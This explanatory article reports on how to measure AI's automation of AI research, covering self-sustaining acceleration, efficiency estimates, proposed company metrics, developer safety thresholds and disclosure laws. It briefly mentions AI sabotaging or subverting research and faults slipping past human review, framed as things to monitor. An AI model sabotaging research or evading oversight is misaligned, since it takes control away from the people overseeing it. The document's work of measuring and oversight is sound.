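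Most indicators fail at least one of these tests. Code output per engineer rises early, but engineers can inflate it by writing longer programs. National output is hard to fake but responds late. Algorithmic efficiency does better on both counts, but it would also improve faster if a company simply ran more experiments.

### When would acceleration sustain itself?

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham of METR and eight co-authors, defines acceleration as self-sustaining when AI alone is enough to keep speeding up AI progress, with no growth in the number of human researchers, the amount of training compute or any other outside input. A company whose pace of progress doubles once and then stays level does not meet this definition, and neither does a company that automates all its research but whose new ideas become harder to find too quickly for progress to keep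 accelerating.

Cunningham and his co-authors derive the following condition:

r × (gain in research effort per point of capability) × (points of capability gained from better algorithms) > 1

Here r again stands for the returns to research effort. They take it to be 1 because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index and estimate that tripling efficiency adds about 7 points. To keep the loop going, those 7 points would have to triple research effort, so each point would have to raise it by roughly 15%.

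The actual gain seems to have been smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI gave engineers no clear benefit. In 2026, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity. Taken at face value, that is about 9% per point, compounded, though the true figure is probably lower.

However, a recent rise can be hard to see in an average over 16 points. Anthropic's staff reported twice the gain from Claude Mythos Preview as from Claude Opus 4.6. If their reports were accurate and the two models were fewer than about five points apart, that step alone would have passed the 15% threshold. Chan and colleagues think the gains from newer systems are probably close to the threshold.

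The threshold also depends on the estimate of efficiency growth. Published estimates range from 2.5-fold a year, for the first stage of training at the largest scale, to tenfold a year, for everything developers do to improve a model. The table shows how much the threshold changes with the estimate used.

| Yearly growth in efficiency | Yearly growth in research effort | Gain in research effort needed per point |
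|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 3-fold | 18% |
| 3-fold | 3-fold | 15% |
| 10-fold | 3-fold | 7% |
| 3-fold | 5-fold | 23% |
| 10-fold | 5-fold | 11% |

If efficiency is growing tenfold a year and research effort threefold, a gain of 9% per point is already enough. But research effort may be growing faster than threefold. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months, so the share was at most 1% at the start. Tadepalli's simulations also suggested that efficiency growth is the number most worth measuring precisely.

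AI companies hold most of the missing data. Cunningham and colleagues ask above all for data on how fast efficiency is growing inside each company, how companies divide research spending among people, experiments and running AI, and what share of technical advances AI produces. They found no public data on how much companies spend on running AI for research.

Spending figures would help separate AI's contribution from everything else. Suppose a company spends 40% of its research budget on people, 50% on experimental compute and 10% on running AI researchers. In a year, its staff doubles, its experimental compute triples and its use of AI grows 20-fold. Weighting each input by its share of spending gives

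2^0.4 × 3^0.5 × 20^0.1 ≈ 3.1

Research effort has grown about threefold. On a logarithmic scale, experimental compute accounts for about half of that growth, and people and AI for about a quarter each. The calculation leaves out improvements in the quality of each AI researcher, so it gives only a lower estimate of AI's share.

The most direct test would be to give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental compute, but this would be expensive. It would be much cheaper to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both.

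### What companies could track

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 measures, which they sort by how a company would collect them.

| Source | Measures |
|---|---|
| Experiments | AI's performance on research tasks; AI alone compared with people alone and with mixed teams; whether oversight systems catch an AI told to sabotage research; tests for misaligned behaviour; the yearly fall in compute needed for a fixed performance |
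| Surveys | How much staff use AI and how much it helps them; how far AI takes part in high-stakes decisions |
| Daily operations | How researchers spend their time; how many faults in AI's work get past review; real attempts by AI to subvert research |
| Company records | The number of researchers and the spread of their performance; how compute divides among activities; compute as a share of research spending; what AI may do without human approval |

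Many of these measurements are ambiguous on their own. If compute takes up a growing share of spending, AI may be replacing researchers, or the company may be training bigger models. Knowing what the compute is used for would help, because automation should shift it towards running AI inside the company. Similarly, a company might employ fewer researchers because AI has taken over their work or because it is short of money.

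Comparing the performance of AI alone with that of mixed teams of people and AI could give one of the clearest signs of how fast the transition is going. People are still adding something as long as the mixed teams do better. Once AI alone does as well on a wide range of research tasks, human labour is no longer a bottleneck for those tasks. Such studies are expensive because they need skilled researchers as participants, and the results depend on how skilled those people are and how the team divides its work.

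Several of the measures concern oversight rather than speed. If AI takes part in more high-stakes decisions while more of its faults get past review, people are losing control of the research, whatever its pace. Companies could also compare how much AI raises the output of different teams. If it triples the output of the people who make models more capable but raises that of safety researchers by only 50%, safety falls further behind even though both groups are working faster.

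Outsiders can estimate some of these measures, but with large errors. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to final training runs, with the rest going to training that did not directly produce a released model. Whitfill and Wu used a figure from a press report, in which research compute was a third of training compute that year. Different definitions may explain part of the discrepancy, which OpenAI could resolve by publishing a single figure.

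### Signs of four different transitions

The same early acceleration at AI companies could lead to very different outcomes. For each outcome, the table lists what would probably change first and what would be evidence against that outcome.

| Pattern | What would probably change first | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Software-driven explosion | Efficiency improves faster and faster while compute and staff stay on their old paths | Efficiency speeds up only when companies add experimental compute |
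| Explosion that needs better chips | Software gains slow after an early burst, while chips go from design to mass production much sooner | Chip design gets faster but mass production starts no earlier |
| Broad economic growth | Productivity rises in many industries, and new clinical trials and factories take less time | Gains stay within software and the construction of data centres |
| Plateau | Progress slows on new, harder tests even though research spending keeps rising | Only old tests level off, because models are close to the maximum score |

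An early burst of progress in software could easily look like the start of an explosion. Suppose two processes each use half of the compute needed to train a model, and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient. Training then needs 55% as much compute as before, an improvement of about 1.8-fold. Even if that process needed no compute at all, the improvement could not exceed twofold. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of limited burst a growth spurt. They suggest recording which kinds of algorithms AI improves most, and expect the largest gains where checking a change takes few resources, as in making finished models run faster. Large gains from AI in the basic design of models would be stronger evidence of an explosion.

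For hardware, the measurement to track is the total time from the start of a project to mass production. If AI cut the design work on a chip like OpenAI's Jalapeño from 16 months to four, the company could truthfully say it designed chips four times as fast, but the whole project would be only 1.4 times as fast.

The average time taken to complete clinical trials and factories would show a change only years later. A six-year trial that ends in 2027 began in 2021, so its length can't be used to measure AI's effect in 2027. The planned length of new trials is a better measure, as is the number of patients they need, since trials of more effective drugs need fewer. For factories, the better measure is how long each stage takes, from permit to construction to first output, recorded as it finishes.

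Productivity statistics have the same weakness and are also noisy. Suppose productivity growth normally varies by about one percentage point from year to year. If AI raised average growth by one point, economists would need about four years of data to be reasonably sure of the change. A jump to 10% a year would stand out at once, but by then the transition would be well under way. In one survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite, executives expected AI to raise their firms' productivity by only 1.4% over three years, which would be almost impossible to see in national figures.

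AI companies' revenue responds sooner. It has grown about threefold a year, and a sharp rise would show that customers were finding new uses for AI. But revenue leaves out what people gain from cheap or free products. Companies also still pay for much of their research with investors' money, so research budgets could grow because investors expect an intelligence explosion, whether or not one is happening.

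An intelligence explosion confined to a few kinds of work might barely show in economic statistics. The abilities needed to improve algorithms could advance quickly while those that matter to most businesses did not. AI might still improve at other work later, for example if automated researchers found a way for models to learn from far fewer examples.

### The gap between internal and public models

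CSET's workshop report *When AI Builds AI* describes automated AI research as a potential source of "major strategic surprise". If the delay between a model's first use inside a company and its public release stayed constant, it would matter less to outsiders, because public models would improve at the same pace as internal ones.

A growing delay between when a company starts using its models and when it releases them hides acceleration. Suppose the delay is three months, and a year later it has grown to six. Over that year, the public sees only nine months of the company's progress. If the company was working a third faster, its public models would seem to improve at the old pace.

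Companies could prevent this mistake by publishing the date staff started using each model widely and the date customers got access to it. They would not have to reveal how the model works. For models they never release, they could publish scores on a standard set of tests.

### Measuring something that has no natural unit

AI capability has no natural unit, so a claim that AI is improving twice as fast means little without the scale. Suppose three models released a year apart have time horizons of one hour, two hours and eight hours. Progress in the second year is six times as fast as in the first if measured in hours, but only twice as fast if measured in doublings. If the same models score 50%, 75% and 87.5% on a fixed test, progress in percentage points is half as fast in the second year.

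The condition for self-sustaining acceleration partly avoids this problem. If Epoch AI rescaled its index so that every point became two, each new point would add about half as much to research effort, but the same improvement in algorithms would add twice as many points, so the two changes would cancel out.

Algorithmic efficiency can be measured by the number of operations needed to reach a given level of performance, but how fast it grows depends on the size of the model. The computation needed to train a model to match GPT-2 at predicting text has fallen about 700-fold since 2019, or roughly 2.5-fold a year. In one study that Cunningham and colleagues cite, efficiency in initial training grew 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold a year for the largest.

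Time horizons also have a unit, but the figures depend on how evaluators count. ErnestScribbler found that including people's failed attempts raises METR's horizons by 28% to 47%. If a policy took effect at a horizon of, say, 100 hours, its start date would therefore depend partly on how evaluators treated those failed attempts.

Tests also stop showing how fast models are improving as scores approach the maximum. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, which had saturated all of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests. Evaluators can make harder tests and run some of the same models on the old and new ones so that the scores can be compared, but writing a test of month-long research may take months.

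### How company warning thresholds work

Several AI developers have published safety frameworks that set thresholds for dangerous capabilities or for the automation of research. A developer is supposed to take extra precautions when it or one of its models crosses a threshold. Thresholds should give warning before the danger arrives, so a developer can cross one while the risk is still low.

Cotra explains the threshold for automated research that Anthropic has used since July 2026. Overall progress in capabilities must be twice as fast as the fastest rate the company sustained before AI contributed much to its research, or Anthropic must expect it to become so. The acceleration must also plausibly come from AI automating research rather than from faster growth in compute or other inputs.

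In August, Anthropic said its models did not meet the threshold. But it had become less confident of this because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate, according to a news report carried by Webull. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

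The review came out in November, almost four months after the date it covers. According to Cotra, Anthropic wrote that same week in its S-1 (the document a US company files before selling shares to the public) that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, though Cotra thinks Anthropic already has.

The disagreement is partly about how to act on an uncertain number. METR's interval for the acceleration at Anthropic included values above and below 2. If a company waits until its central estimate reaches 2, the true figure has about an even chance of being above 2 already. Acting as soon as 2 became plausible would give an earlier warning but cause some false alarms. A threshold meant as an early warning should probably be triggered when 2 becomes plausible, and the company should say so before it gets close.

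The condition about causes is even more open to dispute. A company that doubled its pace could attribute much of the gain to experimental compute, as Tadepalli does for Anthropic, and conclude that it had not met the threshold.

Companies can also rewrite their thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the changes to the company's policy. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, observes that more specific definitions have replaced simple statements. These are easier for outsiders to check. But when a company changes a threshold it is about to reach, outsiders need to know whether it would have crossed the old one.

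Outside review has already exposed weak arguments. METR reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report, from February 2026, and did not think Anthropic had adequately supported its conclusion that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low (*Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*).

Google DeepMind has separate thresholds for automating and accelerating machine-learning research. According to the forecasting site FutureSearch, the documentation for the company's Gemini 4 Argon model lists both as not reached. FutureSearch gives a roughly 30% chance that Google DeepMind will report crossing one of them by late 2027. The chance of an actual crossing could be higher, because the forecast covers only what the company reports.

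Anthropic and OpenAI publish figures on staff productivity and on how often people have to step in to help AI agents. But *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that neither company has said what values would lead it to limit automation. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* doesn't propose a clear cut-off either. If review faults doubled next year, for example, nobody outside the companies would know whether they considered that acceptable.

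### What the law makes companies disclose

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risks from using their models internally. New York's RAISE Act has similar rules on frameworks and incidents, and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce large-scale risks and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office.

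These laws are mainly about safety and reveal little about the speed of research. Chan and colleagues find that mandatory reporting rules either do not adequately cover companies' use of AI in their own research or do not specify which indicators they must report. A developer could therefore describe its safety procedures in detail without disclosing how much of its research is done by AI, how it divides its compute or how fast its algorithms are improving.

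Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to give officials and independent auditors standard reports on these matters. The reports would also cover how a company decides to use a new model more widely in its own research, and any incidents involving internal systems. Governments could pay outside organisations to check the figures.

Anthropic redacted most of METR's best evidence on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. A description of a new training method could help a competitor directly, but a statement that efficiency tripled last year would reveal much less. Even that statement might encourage rivals to spend more, though. Mowshowitz thinks the US Congress should ask to see METR's full report.

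*Measuring AI R&D Automation* suggests that governments collect the most sensitive figures confidentially and perhaps publish only industry totals. Totals conceal each company's figure better when more companies take part. If only two did, each could subtract its own figure from the total to learn its rival's. An industry total could also hide the most important differences between companies. If one of four equally large companies doubled its pace and the others did not change, the average would rise by only 25%.
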